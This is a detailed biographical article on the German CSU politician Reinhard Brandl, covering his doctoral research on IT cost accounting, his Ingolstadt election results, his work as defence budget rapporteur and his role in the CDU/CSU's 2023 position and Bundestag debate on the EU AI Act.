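# Reinhard Brandl: career of a CSU budget and digital politician

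## Education, doctorate and work before parliament

Reinhard Brandl (born 1977 in Ingolstadt) is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), a conservative party that stands for election only in Bavaria. He has represented Ingolstadt in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since October 2009. He is an industrial engineer with a doctorate in informatics. In parliament he worked on defence and the federal budget, and from 2021 to 2025 he was digital policy spokesperson for the joint parliamentary group of the CSU and its larger sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). Since May 2025 he has been Parliamentary Secretary of the CSU members. The holder of this parliamentary post (Parlamentarischer Geschäftsführer in German) organises votes, speakers and the agenda for colleagues, and is not a junior minister despite the title.

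### Parties, votes and offices in the Bundestag

These posts are hard to understand without knowing the unusual arrangement between the CDU and the CSU. The CSU stands only in Bavaria and the CDU in every other German state, so they never compete for the same voter. Section 10 of the Bundestag's Rules of Procedure allows members of different parties to form one parliamentary group if the parties pursue similar aims and do not compete in any state, according to the Bundestag's data handbook. The Federal Returning Officer, who oversees national elections, explains in the note *Joint parliamentary group of the CDU/CSU* that they remain two parties in elections and that each has to clear the 5 per cent threshold by itself.

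That threshold applies to second votes. Each voter has a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second vote for a party list, and the second votes determine how many seats a party receives overall. Voters can split the two between parties, and many in Ingolstadt do. In the 2025 election, according to the Federal Returning Officer, Brandl received 91,839 first votes (47.1 per cent) and the CSU received 78,649 second votes (40.3 per cent), so about 13,000 more people voted for him than for his party.

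Within the joint CDU/CSU group, the CSU members form their own regional group (Landesgruppe). The two parties renew the arrangement after each election. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Vereinbarung über die Fortführung der Fraktionsgemeinschaft zwischen CDU und CSU*, the agreement for the parliament that Brandl entered in 2009, kept the principle that each half of the group consists of the members of an independent party, and the CSU half had its own officers. According to a history from the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, the foundation close to the CSU, the regional group also adopted its own rules of procedure, which took precedence for its members in cases of doubt, and from the start the joint group could take no decision on Germany's federal structure without the CSU.

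The two bodies also share leaders. In the 2010 organisation chart of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group (Fraktion), the chair of the CSU regional group was first deputy to the leader of the whole group. The regional group's Parliamentary Secretary, the post Brandl now holds, was deputy to the whole group's First Parliamentary Secretary. Below them were 21 working groups, one for each policy field, each with a chair or spokesperson. A spokesperson leads the parliamentary group's work in a policy field and speaks for the group on it.

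A rapporteur (Berichterstatter) has the narrower job of examining one subject for a committee. In the Budget Committee, the subject is usually one section of the federal budget, roughly one ministry. According to the Bundestag research service's guide to the budget procedure, the work goes first to small teams of rapporteurs, then to the members of each parliamentary group, and then to the full committee. Government and opposition members sit on the same team. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 65. und 66. Sitzung*, a committee agenda for the 2024 budget, lists the Social Democrat Dennis Rohde as lead rapporteur for parliament's own budget, with Christian Haase of the CDU/CSU group and the Green Sven-Christian Kindler among the co-rapporteurs. The committee had a proposal from the rapporteurs before it. Brandl was a rapporteur for the Interior Ministry and the German security authorities, according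 to *Reinhard Brandl* (2017), a speaker profile by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

### School, military service and two engineering degrees

The main source for Brandl's life before politics is his official Bundestag biography, which is based on his own statements. He finished school in 1996 at the Willibald-Gymnasium in Eichstätt, a town west of Ingolstadt, and did his basic military service with the air force at Manching-Oberstimm until 1997. He then studied industrial engineering, a German degree that combines engineering with business economics, at the University of Karlsruhe and graduated in 2003. For the last two years of his studies he was also at the Institut National Polytechnique in Grenoble, from which he holds a French engineering degree, *Ingénieur en génie industriel*.

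From 2003 to 2006 Brandl was a doctoral candidate at the carmaker BMW in Munich, where he worked at the competence centre for IT architectures. In this arrangement, which is common in German engineering, the company employs the candidate and supplies the problem, while a university professor supervises the thesis. Brandl's supervisor was Martin Bichler, who held the chair of Internet-based Business Systems at the Technical University of Munich. The university's Faculty of Informatics awarded Brandl the doctorate (Dr. rer. nat.) in 2007.

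### The thesis: who pays for a shared server?

Brandl's thesis combines the two fields in which he later specialised, budgets and digital technology. It was published in English as a 225-page book the year after his doctorate. Brandl (2008), in *Cost Accounting for Shared IT Infrastructures*, starts from the standard distinction between direct and indirect costs. A direct cost clearly belongs to one department or product, like the steel in a car door. An indirect cost is shared by several and cannot be fully traced back to each. Ordinary cost accounting first assigns costs to departments and then to the products they make. Departments that make no products, such as IT, pass their costs on to those that do, partly to give those departments a reason to economise.

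A shared server is an indirect cost that is hard to divide, because several departments use it at the same time and its price is largely the same however much they use it. The company therefore needs an allocation key, a rule for dividing the bill, but simple rules such as dividing by headcount have little to do with how much each department uses the server. In their 2007 journal article *Cost accounting for shared IT infrastructures*, Brandl, Bichler and Ströbel argue that companies regularly work with biased keys, and that these cause free-rider problems, in which a department with heavy demands leaves part of its bill to the others and has no reason to use less.

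Brandl proposed measuring once, under controlled conditions, and afterwards only counting. Continuous measurement would be difficult because one click by a customer may set off work on a web server, an application server and a database, each of which is handling hundreds of other requests in the same second. To attribute every slice of processor time to the right user, the company would have to log all of it, and the logging itself would use capacity and cost money.

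His method runs as follows. The IT department first defines its services in terms that a customer would recognise, such as looking up an order. Before a large organisation launches an application it normally runs load tests anyway, in which simulated users send requests to the system to see whether it copes. The department uses these tests to record how much work each service causes on the machines involved. In the simplest case it sends a known number of identical requests and divides the processor's total busy time by that number. The result is the service's resource profile, an estimate of what one call consumes. Once the application is in use, the department counts only how often each user or department calls each service, which is cheap. The number of calls times the profile gives the consumption, and consumption decides the share of the bill:

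share of service *i* = (calls of *i* × profile of *i*) ÷ (sum of calls × profile over all services)

An invented example shows how much can hang on this. Suppose a server costs 1,400 euros and runs two services.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Processor time per call | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| Total processor time | 600 s | 800 s |
| Charge if the company splits by calls | 1,050 euros | 350 euros |
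| Charge if it splits by use | 600 euros | 800 euros |

If the company counts only calls, A's users pay three quarters of the bill, although B uses the processor for longer. A's users pay 450 euros too much, and B's users pay less than half of what their service costs. The second split still allocates the whole 1,400 euros, including the cost of the hours when the server was idle. This is a full-cost approach, which covers both fixed and variable costs. A company that charged its departments only for direct costs and variable overheads would leave out the fixed price of the machine.

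The method depends on accurate profiles. According to the publisher's description of Brandl's book, it was not obvious that estimates from load tests would be accurate enough, particularly across different types of services and with volatile workloads. A call that uses 20 ms of processor time on a quiet test machine might use more on a busy one or on a different make of machine. Brandl and colleagues therefore required profiles to be unbiased and precise even when the workload varies and the equipment is mixed.

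The invented example gives some idea of how precise the profiles need to be. If the load test overstates B's profile by a tenth, at 88 ms, B's charge rises from 800 to about 832 euros, an error of 32 euros compared with 450 from counting calls. If the test overstates both profiles by a tenth, the charges do not change, because the error cancels out in the division. A cost key can therefore use fairly rough profiles, provided that they are wrong in the same direction and by a similar proportion.

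Brandl built a software toolkit for the method and tested it in two rounds of experiments on database applications spread over several layers of servers. BMW provided the infrastructure. He examined the resource profiles themselves in the first round, then used them in the second as inputs for queueing network models, which describe mathematically how requests compete for the same machines. These models predict how busy the machines will be and how long users will wait, based on the work each request causes and the rate at which requests arrive. The experimenter can then compare the predictions with measurements from the real system under the same load.

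This is a harder test than dividing a bill. In a simple textbook model of a single processor that its users share equally, the average response time is the processor time of a call divided by the idle fraction of the processor. If the invented server's 1,400 seconds of work arrive within 2,000 seconds, the processor is busy 70 per cent of the time, and a call to service A should take 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67 ms. If both profiles are overstated by a tenth, the cost shares and therefore the bill stay the same, but the calculated load rises to 77 per cent and the predicted response time to 22 ÷ 0.23, or about 96 ms, which is more than 40 per cent too high.

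Brandl reports that his estimates led to "very accurate performance predictions". This is his own assessment, and the abstract of his thesis gives no error margin. If the forecasts stayed accurate under different loads, the profiles behind them were probably good enough for accounting, which is a less demanding use. A more practical problem remains, because a profile describes the software as it stood on the day of the load test, and a new version or a much larger database can make it out of date. The saving therefore lasts only as long as somebody keeps the tests current.

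In the last part of the research, Brandl examined how the method could fit into BMW's existing IT processes and carried out a feasibility study on applications written in Java, a programming language common in large firms. Such a study can establish that a company could bill its departments this way, but it is not evidence that BMW went on to do so.

Brandl had presented the idea to other researchers while his thesis was still in progress or barely finished. Besides the journal article with Bichler and Michael Ströbel, he wrote a conference paper alone, *Services and resource profiles as metrics for the allocation of IT infrastructure* (Brandl 2007). Its title names both parts of the method, which counts services and weights each count by a resource profile.

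### Family firm, consultancy and party offices

Brandl left research and in 2007 and 2008 was part of the management of the family firm, Erhard Brandl Dipl.-Ing., in Eitensheim, the village near Ingolstadt where he grew up. The *Erhard Brandl Dipl. Ing* entry in Bayern International's company database lists the firm under metal structures, building fitting, metalworking and agricultural machinery. In 2009 he moved to Munich as a consultant with the international management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, but left within the year when he won his seat.

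Brandl joined the Junge Union Bayern, the CSU's youth organisation, in 1993, when he was 15 or 16, and remained a member until 2013. He joined the CSU itself in 1997, the year he began his studies. In his Bundestag biography he mentions holding various party offices since then at local, county, district and state level, but he doesn't name them, so it is hard to judge how much standing he had in the party before 2009. When Ingolstadt elected him to the Bundestag that autumn, he was 32 and had worked for about six years, half of them on his thesis at BMW.

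## Member for Ingolstadt and budget politician, 2009 to 2021

### Four elections after Seehofer

When Brandl first stood in Ingolstadt in September 2009, the CSU had held the seat since 1953. Horst Seehofer, the member since 1980, had left the Bundestag in 2008 to head Bavaria's state government as Minister-President. Germany does not normally hold by-elections, so Matthäus Strebl, a candidate from the CSU's list, took over the seat for the remaining months.

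Brandl won with 57.2 per cent of first votes. The Social Democrat Ursula Engelen-Kefer, a former deputy head of the German trade union confederation, came second with 15.4 per cent. Brandl's result was 8.7 points below Seehofer's in 2005, but the CSU's share of second votes in the constituency fell by only about three points over the same period. Much of the difference was therefore probably a personal vote for Seehofer that did not transfer to Brandl, a 32-year-old newcomer.

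| Election | CSU candidate, first votes | CSU in Ingolstadt, second votes | CSU in Bavaria, second votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (Seehofer) | 65.9% | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| 2009 (Brandl) | 57.2% | 49.6% | 42.5% |
| 2013 (Brandl) | 61.5% | 55.9% | 49.3% |
| 2017 (Brandl) | 49.5% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| 2021 (Brandl) | 44.9% | 34.6% | 31.7% |

Brandl's results rose and fell with his party's. In 2017, when the right-wing AfD took 15.1 per cent of second votes in Ingolstadt, he lost 12 points, while the CSU lost 10.5 across Bavaria and 14.2 in his constituency. In 2021 he lost 4.6 points, while the party lost 7.1 both in Bavaria and in Ingolstadt. Boundary changes before the 2013 and 2017 elections make these comparisons slightly imprecise.

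Brandl ran 5.6 points ahead of the CSU list in 2013 and 10.3 points ahead in 2021. Some of the extra votes probably came from supporters of the liberal FDP, whose list won 10.6 per cent in 2021 while its candidate won 5.8. He has also sat on the Eichstätt district council since 2014, according to his Bundestag biography.

### From the interior budget to the defence budget

Brandl sat on the Bundestag's Budget and Defence Committees by May 2017, according to the ICDS profile from that month, and was still a rapporteur for the Interior Ministry. His official biography lists no committee seats for his first two terms, so it does not show when he joined either committee. The German constitution requires the Bundestag to have a Defence Committee, and an ordinary law requires a Budget Committee (*Verzeichnis der Ausschüsse*, 2025).

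Brandl took on the defence budget between May 2017 and the first half of 2018, most likely when the parliamentary groups distributed posts after the September 2017 election. In her *Rede der Bundesministerin der Verteidigung, Dr. Ursula von der Leyen, zum Haushaltsgesetz* (2018), given to the Bundestag on 21 November 2018, the defence minister thanked him as chief rapporteur (Hauptberichterstatter) and noted that this was the second defence budget he had brought through that year. He handled two in one year because the parties took until March 2018 to form a government, which delayed the 2018 budget until the summer.

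Five other members, one from each of the other parliamentary groups, examined the defence budget with him. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/64* (2018), the verbatim record of the same debate, lists them as Dennis Rohde (SPD), Martin Hohmann (AfD), Karsten Klein (FDP), Michael Leutert (The Left) and Tobias Lindner (Greens). Von der Leyen thanked the whole team for constructive work, although all five except Rohde belonged to the opposition.

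Brandl also held posts in similar fields outside the committees. In 2014 he joined the board of the Gesellschaft für Sicherheitspolitik (Society for Security Policy), an association that organises public talks and discussions on defence and foreign affairs, and in 2019 he became one of its vice-presidents. Since 2017 he has been a trustee of the public fund that invests the money German nuclear operators paid for the disposal of their waste.

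He returned to the finances of the security authorities in February 2024, when the CDU/CSU group proposed him for the Vertrauensgremium, a small body of Budget Committee members that examines the secret budgets of the intelligence services. The Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Vertrauensgremiums gemäß § 10a Absatz 2 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (2024) contains the nomination.

### How the Budget Committee controls military spending

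The committee can stop a weapons project by refusing the money when it revises the annual budget or by refusing the contract when the ministry is ready to sign.

Each year, the rapporteurs first work through Einzelplan 14, the defence section of the government's draft budget. The committee then settles the open points of the whole federal budget in a final revision session (Bereinigungssitzung) in November, shortly before the plenary debate. Late changes arrive as a list of budget lines, each with the old amount, the change and the new amount. For the 2018 session, the finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) proposed in its *Deckblatt zum Einzelplan 14* (2018) to cut payments to departing soldiers by 47.8 million euros, to about 675 million, because fewer soldiers were leaving. The money was to cover higher costs elsewhere in the defence budget. The ministry also proposed a new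 line of 9 million euros for the TLVS air-defence system.

Although nine million euros buys very little air defence, a new budget line gives a project a legal place in the budget, and the committee can attach a commitment authorisation (Verpflichtungsermächtigung) to it. The ministry can then sign a contract now and pay in later years. Without an authorisation, it could not order a ship that takes eight years to build, because each budget covers a single year. The money for those later payments must still come from future budgets, so a government can start more projects than it will be able to pay for.

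Delays cause the opposite problem, leaving the ministry with money it cannot spend in time. In the 2018 budget, the first that Brandl handled as chief rapporteur, the coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD created a reserve for arms investment so that unspent funds could remain available in later years. The FDP asked the government for details in a written question, which the Bundestag published with the answer as *Transparenter Umgang mit Rüstungsinvestitionen* (2019). A reserve removes the pressure to spend money before the year ends, but it makes it harder for members to tell from one year's budget how much the ministry will spend.

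The Budget Committee must separately approve any defence contract worth more than 25 million euros before the defence ministry can sign it. The ministry prepares a "25-million submission" (25-Millionen-Vorlage), which the finance ministry sends to the committee. The Defence Committee also gives its opinion. Each submission has a rapporteur from every parliamentary group, as on the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* from autumn 2025. At this stage members can examine details that a budget line leaves open, such as the supplier, the number of units and the price.

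The threshold is low for military equipment, so the committee sees many contracts. Von der Leyen told the Bundestag that the value of arms spending the procurement office had to prepare for such submissions had grown fivefold between the parliament elected in 2009 and the one elected in 2013. In 2025 the defence ministry sent the committee more than 100 submissions, which the ministry says is a record. A handful of rapporteurs with small staffs can hardly examine so many in equal depth.

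### The defence budget for 2019

Brandl's speech of 21 November 2018 is his fullest statement from these years on the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Speaking for the CDU/CSU group, he said it was a good day for the Bundeswehr. This praise was predictable, since he was defending a budget he had helped to write, and the problems he admitted are more interesting.

He began with staff, saying that members visiting the troops kept hearing of soldiers who did the work of a higher rank and met every condition for promotion, but could not get it because the budget contained no post at that rank. The coalition had moved money within the personnel budget to create more than 1,000 higher-graded posts, which Brandl said would ease the problem. It had also budgeted for more reservists, so that nobody willing to serve would be turned away for lack of money.

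He conceded that the budget, though growing, did not cover the long list of urgent equipment purchases. The coalition had opened the way for four of them: a heavy transport helicopter, the TLVS air-defence system, the multi-purpose combat ship MKS 180 and new submarines, which Germany was developing with Norway.

MBDA Deutschland, which was bidding for TLVS with the American company Lockheed Martin, has its headquarters in Schrobenhausen, near Brandl's Ingolstadt constituency. The town belonged to the constituency until the boundary change of 2017, but was no longer part of it when he spoke for the project.

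Brandl also argued that von der Leyen had turned the Bundeswehr around after 25 years of shrinking. He said spending on maintenance, procurement, research and development had risen by more than 60 per cent, from about 7.8 billion euros in 2015 to almost 13 billion. The official figures for 2019 support his claim about spending. The BMVg's *Einzelplan 14 / 2019 im Vergleich zum Haushalt 2018* lists 4.4 billion euros for maintenance and 8.3 billion for arms investment, a total of 12.7 billion, or 63 per cent more than his figure for 2015. But these are budgeted sums and don't measure how much equipment works. Hohmann, who spoke just before him, said the readiness of the main weapons systems was at a record low.

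The most detailed part of the speech concerned the procurement office in Koblenz, the BAAINBw. Brandl said its staff had handled the growth in spending with hardly any new colleagues and had reached their limit. He mainly blamed the way the office was organised, because the Bundeswehr bought a pencil with the same structure and procedures as a warship. A conventional public authority with fixed procedures is good at repetitive tasks, but buying a warship requires different people at each stage. Soldiers describe what they want, engineers turn it into a specification, and lawyers negotiate the contract. Engineers then supervise construction while specialists build the harbour facilities, and finally soldiers train the crews. Brandl wanted an organisation flexible enough to move people between these tasks. He ruled out privatisation, because he thought civil service job security was the Bundeswehr's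 greatest advantage as an employer, and he wanted fewer outside staff.

Brandl, an industrial engineer, diagnosed the problem but left the solution to the minister, asking for it within "weeks and months". Marcus Faber of the FDP called out to ask why it could not come now.

Outside staff were a delicate subject that week because the Federal Court of Auditors had found that the ministry broke procurement law when it hired consultants. Klein demanded to know who was responsible and threatened a committee of inquiry. Rohde, from Brandl's coalition partner, the SPD, pointed out that the ministry had reported only 2.9 million euros of consultancy for 2016. That figure used the Budget Committee's narrow definition, and all outside services came to 150 million. Brandl, who had briefly been a consultant himself, did not mention the auditors' findings and told the minister that he trusted her. The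 Defence Committee opened an inquiry early in 2019.

Klein also objected that almost 30 per cent of the commitments for the coming years had no ordinary funding. The coalition had covered them with a "global spending cut" (globale Minderausgabe), which requires the ministry to save a fixed sum but lets it decide later where. He called this putting projects in a shop window knowing that some of them would never happen. He added that the government's medium-term plan was more than 10 billion euros short of its promise to spend 1.5 per cent of economic output on defence. Von der Leyen replied that in her 13 years as a minister the actual budget had always turned out higher than the medium-term plan, and asked the opposition to judge her by the 2020 budget.

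Klein's warning proved partly right. The ministry cancelled the helicopter tender in September 2020 because the offers were too expensive, and TLVS never reached a contract. The committee approved the ship in June 2020 and the submarines a year later, so two of Brandl's four key projects got through both stages before the 2021 election.

The AfD rejected the budget as too small and asked for more money for aircraft maintenance, ammunition and a new assault rifle, although Hohmann thanked the government for including the helicopter. The Left argued that no military threat to Germany was foreseeable in 2019, in a motion published as the Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag zu der dritten Beratung des Gesetzentwurfs der Bundesregierung* (2018).

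### Eurofighters and the Eurodrone

Two later contracts brought work to Airbus, one of the region's large employers. The company assembles the Eurofighter combat aircraft in Manching, according to its *Deutschland bestellt 20 neue Eurofighter für die Luftverteidigung* (2025). Manching borders Ingolstadt and lies outside the constituency, but many of Brandl's voters can easily commute there.

In November 2020 the Budget Committee released 5.5 billion euros for 38 Eurofighters, according to Shephard Media's *Green light given for German Quadriga Eurofighters*. That is about 145 million euros per aircraft, and the total equals roughly four fifths of the ministry's 2019 budget for all military procurement, which was 6.8 billion euros. The new aircraft were to replace the oldest in the fleet, which the ministry said would otherwise need a long and costly overhaul because manufacturers no longer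 made important spare parts for them. The ministry also argued that a more uniform fleet would be more flexible.

The Eurodrone, a surveillance aircraft weighing more than 10 tonnes, was politically harder. Germany was developing it with France, Italy and Spain, with Airbus as the main contractor. In December 2020 the SPD refused to fund armed drones, which surprised its coalition partner. In February 2021 the two sides reached a compromise under which Germany would buy no ammunition for the Eurodrone and would not train its operators to use weapons, according to *German Parliament Approves ‘Unarmed’ Eurodrone*, a Russian trade press report from dfnc.ru. Germany was to receive 21 aircraft, the first by 2029.

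The submission reached the committees on 14 April 2021. The Defence Committee agreed in the morning, and the Budget Committee approved the project the same day. The Left noted in a written question (Bundestag, *Serienproduktion der „Eurodrohne“*) that no member of the CDU/CSU or the SPD voted against it or abstained. If Brandl took part in the Budget Committee's vote, he voted in favour. The Left also pointed out that the contract guaranteed the purchase of 63 drones across the four countries, and quoted a headline that called the aircraft an EU combat drone in spite of the compromise.

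Jana Rosenmann, the head of Airbus's drone programme, thanked the members of the Bundestag for their "trust in Airbus" (Defense.info, *Airbus-Led Eurodrone Project Moves Ahead*, 2021). Neither the trade press report on the Eurofighters nor The Left's question names Brandl. His region stood to gain from both orders, but that alone is no evidence that he pushed for them, and the ministry had military reasons for wanting the aircraft.

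## Digital policy spokesperson in opposition, 2021 to 2025

### From the federal budget to digital policy

After the September 2021 election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government, and the CDU/CSU went into opposition. Brandl had sat on the government side since 2009, and as a rapporteur for the defence budget he had helped decide what the Bundeswehr could buy. An opposition spokesperson can question ministers, make speeches and draft motions, but the governing majority nearly always votes those motions down.

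Brandl, who has a doctorate in informatics, became chair of the CDU/CSU's working group on digital policy, probably in mid-December 2021. Chairs are usually the spokespersons for their field, according to *Arbeitskreise und Arbeitsgruppen* (2023), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook. The chapter gives no starting date for Brandl, but it dates the appointments of two other chairs, Tino Sorge for health and Julia Klöckner for economic affairs, to 13 December 2021. The CSU member Sebastian Brehm reported in his newsletter, *Brief aus Berlin* (2021), that the new committees first met that month.

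Brandl was the first CSU politician in the job. The working group first appears in the handbook for the parliament elected in 2013, and the CDU members Thomas Jarzombek and Tankred Schipanski led it before him. Defence, the other field Brandl knew well, went to his CSU colleague Florian Hahn.

The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 37. Sitzung* (2023) also lists Brandl as a CDU/CSU member of the Digital Committee. He shared digital policy with two CDU colleagues, Ronja Kemmer and Nadine Schön. According to her *Lebenslauf* (2026), Kemmer was the group's Obfrau in the committee, the member who coordinates colleagues there and negotiates with the other groups. She had held the same role in the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI from 2018 to 2020, and she was often more prominent than Brandl on AI. Schön was a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group.

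### Digital administration, data and start-ups

The group's main complaint about digital administration was that too many ministries were in charge. In a September 2022 motion, the group called on the government to end the "chaos of responsibilities" and create a real digital ministry with control over a digital budget. The group's example was the AI Act, the EU law that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The justice and economics ministries formally shared the lead on it, but the digital ministry was supposed to conduct the negotiations in Brussels.

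Brandl made the same criticism a year later. He said that the digital minister, Volker Wissing, had quite sensible views, at least in newspaper interviews, but no say, while Justice Minister Marco Buschmann and Economics Minister Robert Habeck had a say but kept silent. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD answered this line of attack by asking who had resisted a lead digital ministry for years, an awkward question for the CDU and CSU, which had governed for 16 years without creating one.

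The CDU and CSU digital policy spokespersons from the Bundestag and the state parliaments also met in Dresden that September. In their *Gemeinsame Erklärung der 2. Tagung der digitalpolitischen Sprecherinnen und Sprecher* (2022), they described digitalisation as a task for every policy field and expected it to make companies and public administration more efficient.

The group wanted to make it easier to use personal data in developing AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires developers to have a legal ground for this, but the general grounds, such as consent, are poorly suited to training large models. The group proposed a special rule linking the GDPR to the AI Act's provisions on training data. Kemmer went further and called for a "paradigm shift" towards more workable data protection. The FDP, often close to the CDU/CSU on business matters,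 replied in committee that using more personal data might be right in places but would get completely out of hand without conditions.

In the Bundestag in October 2023, Jarzombek argued for state orders to start-ups. He said American technology companies had grown large because first DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and then the defence department gave them gigantic contracts. He asked where the German government's orders for AI start-ups were, and pointed out that Baden-Württemberg had placed a large one with Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg. Brandl had years of experience with military procurement, but his own speech in that debate was about regulation.

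### The motion of July 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, for example in recruitment. It left most other uses largely unregulated. ChatGPT appeared while the other EU institutions were still working on the text. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, mostly postponed rules for generative AI. The European Parliament included such rules in its version on 14 June 2023. The final negotiations between the three institutions, known as the trilogue, were due to end that year.

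The CDU/CSU group tabled its motion, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), three weeks after the European Parliament's vote. Friedrich Merz, the group's leader, and Alexander Dobrindt, the chair of the CSU regional group, signed it on behalf of all members, so it records the position that Brandl represented as spokesperson but is not his personal text. The group's verdict on the Parliament's version was "mixed". It welcomed more room for the rules of individual industries and clearer criteria for high-risk systems, and listed what the German government should still change.

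One of the group's demands was a definition of AI centred on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. Both EU versions still covered older logic-based systems, in which people write the rules, and the group feared that conventional software already in use would fall under the Act. The definition it wanted would have spared many companies paperwork for ordinary programs. However, how a program gets its rules is an imperfect guide to harm, because a benefits office can wrongly refuse a claim with hand-written rules as well as with a trained model.

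The group also wanted lighter rules for foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The European Parliament had proposed duties for everyone who develops them. The group would have required documentation only from very large developers, named on a list based on clear criteria. It took the idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, which reserves its strictest duties for the biggest platforms. Smaller developers would have had only the duties that apply to systems that are not high-risk. The documentation was meant to help companies that build products on somebody else's model, because they can meet their own legal duties only if they know enough about that model. Companies that bought from a small developer would have had no right to this information.

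The group's third demand was to delete the fundamental-rights assessment proposed by the European Parliament, which would have required organisations to examine how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it. The group argued that the Act already protected fundamental rights sufficiently and that the new requirements were far more detailed than any existing standard. If the assessment stayed, the group wanted at least to drop a six-week consultation. Its argument that the assessment was superfluous is doubtful, because the Act's other safeguards mostly bind the manufacturer, who cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use a product.

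On enforcement, the group asked the government to prevent "large authorities in Brussels" with sprawling structures. It also demanded that every member state interpret and enforce the Act in the same way. It cited the GDPR as a warning because it thought a restrictive reading and fragmented supervision had put Germany at a disadvantage.

The group also wanted wider exemptions for research and testing, and to treat educational software as high-risk only if it decided who was admitted to a school or university. It wanted to remove the environment from the criteria for high-risk systems, because otherwise almost every use of AI might count as high-risk.

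### Brandl's speech of 13 October 2023

The Bundestag debated the motion for just over an hour on a Friday morning. Kemmer, who opened for the CDU/CSU, accused the government of missing deadlines and being largely absent from the negotiations, and warned that well-known AI companies were threatening to leave Europe. Schön complained about the other speakers' gloom and said nobody could tell what the government wanted. Brandl was the last of the CDU/CSU's four speakers.

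He began the speech with the interns in his office, who write greetings, draft letters and research topics for him. A year earlier they had mainly used Google, he said, but now they typed his instructions straight into ChatGPT. Although they were there to learn to write, he had decided to praise rather than scold them, because he thought people who mastered these tools would do better on the labour market. He predicted that in a few years employers would require them in job advertisements, as they now require Word or Excel.

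Brandl based his main argument on figures that the group had also used in its motion. Of all large language models, 73 per cent came from the United States, 15 per cent from China and 12 per cent from the rest of the world, including Europe. He said the real question was how to get more to happen in Europe, not how to regulate this 12 per cent as completely and perfectly as possible. Regulation could help more happen there, he said, "but not the regulation" then under negotiation in Brussels.

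This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell or provide AI in the EU wherever they are based, so American providers such as OpenAI would have to comply as well as the 12 per cent. The figures also count models, not the people who use them. Brandl's argument about the burden on small firms was better. He said German AI companies did not know whether the Act would apply to them, how much work the conformity checks would involve or what they risked if they missed a requirement. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, speaking for the governing coalition, had similarly said that Microsoft and Google could brush such bureaucracy aside while small companies suffered most.

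Brandl then wrongly said that the group had learned "nothing" about the government's position that morning. Michael Theurer (FDP), a junior minister for digital affairs, had told the chamber that the government wanted only self-regulation for foundation models. Franziska Brantner (Greens), his counterpart at the economics ministry, had said the same, adding that the self-regulation should be binding and that the law should regulate applications according to risk. Brandl's complaint was more justified for the preceding months. Petra Sitte of The Left, who wanted stricter rules than he did, also said that the government's answers to her group's questions left its negotiating position unclear.

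Brandl also asked Habeck, who was in the chamber, for an official government statement on how Germany would deal with the coming "industrial revolution".

He then returned to how the rules affected companies and read from a statement that Aleph Alpha had written for a parliamentary hearing. The CDU/CSU had invited the company to the hearing. Aleph Alpha reported that uncertainty about the rules was making founders and investors hold back. It knew the market well, but it also stood to gain from lighter rules.

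At the end, Brandl said that Europe was losing ground every month and had no large language model with a substantial share of the world market. He saw the task as ensuring that Europe played any part at all.

Other speakers mentioned more extreme dangers. Theurer cited Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity, but said one did not have to go that far. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the Digital Committee, mentioned the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as one of those who warn of risks. The sources consulted contain no statement by Brandl on risks from advanced AI.

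### The objections

Brantner attacked the demands on enforcement, saying the CDU/CSU could not reject both a strong European authority and differing interpretations by national authorities.

Her paraphrase was slightly unfair, because the group had objected to *large* authorities, and a small office can have strong powers. A board of national regulators that could make binding decisions might also have met both demands. But the group proposed neither, and the GDPR, its own warning example, is evidence against such a board. The GDPR leaves enforcement mainly to national authorities, which coordinate through a European board, and this arrangement had produced the differences the group complained about. Jarzombek and Brandl both spoke after Brantner but did not answer her.

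The Social Democrat Armand Zorn said that CDU and CSU members of the European Parliament had voted for that parliament's version of the Act, yet the group in Berlin was now demanding the opposite. Brandl addressed this only indirectly, when Funke-Kaiser interrupted to ask whether he had spoken to "his" Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had drafted the law. Without saying whether he had, Brandl replied that the group was in close contact with its colleagues in the European Parliament, who thought exactly as it did but had to make compromises. Rößner called out that they had helped to pass the text.

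Brandl's answer plausibly explains the vote, since members often support a compromise they would not have written. It also means the group was asking the German government to reopen parts of a deal that its own colleagues had accepted. However, Zorn overstated the conflict, because the group had praised several of the European Parliament's changes.

Zorn was also wrong to say that the motion contained no proposal on generative AI, as it had a detailed section on foundation models. On this point the positions did not divide along the lines that Brandl's speech suggested:

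| | Rules for developers of foundation models |
|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Legal duties for all, with copyright disclosure for generative models |
| CDU/CSU group, July 2023 | Documentation duties for very large developers only, no copyright duties |
| German government, October 2023 | Self-regulation, with legal duties for applications according to risk |

The CDU/CSU wanted more legal regulation of the largest developers than the government did, although it accused the government of failing to stand up for innovation. Theurer said that some points in the motion were guiding the government in the negotiations. Schön seized on this because earlier coalition speakers had criticised the motion. Holger Becker (SPD), by contrast, wondered why the CDU/CSU attacked a government it agreed with on so much.

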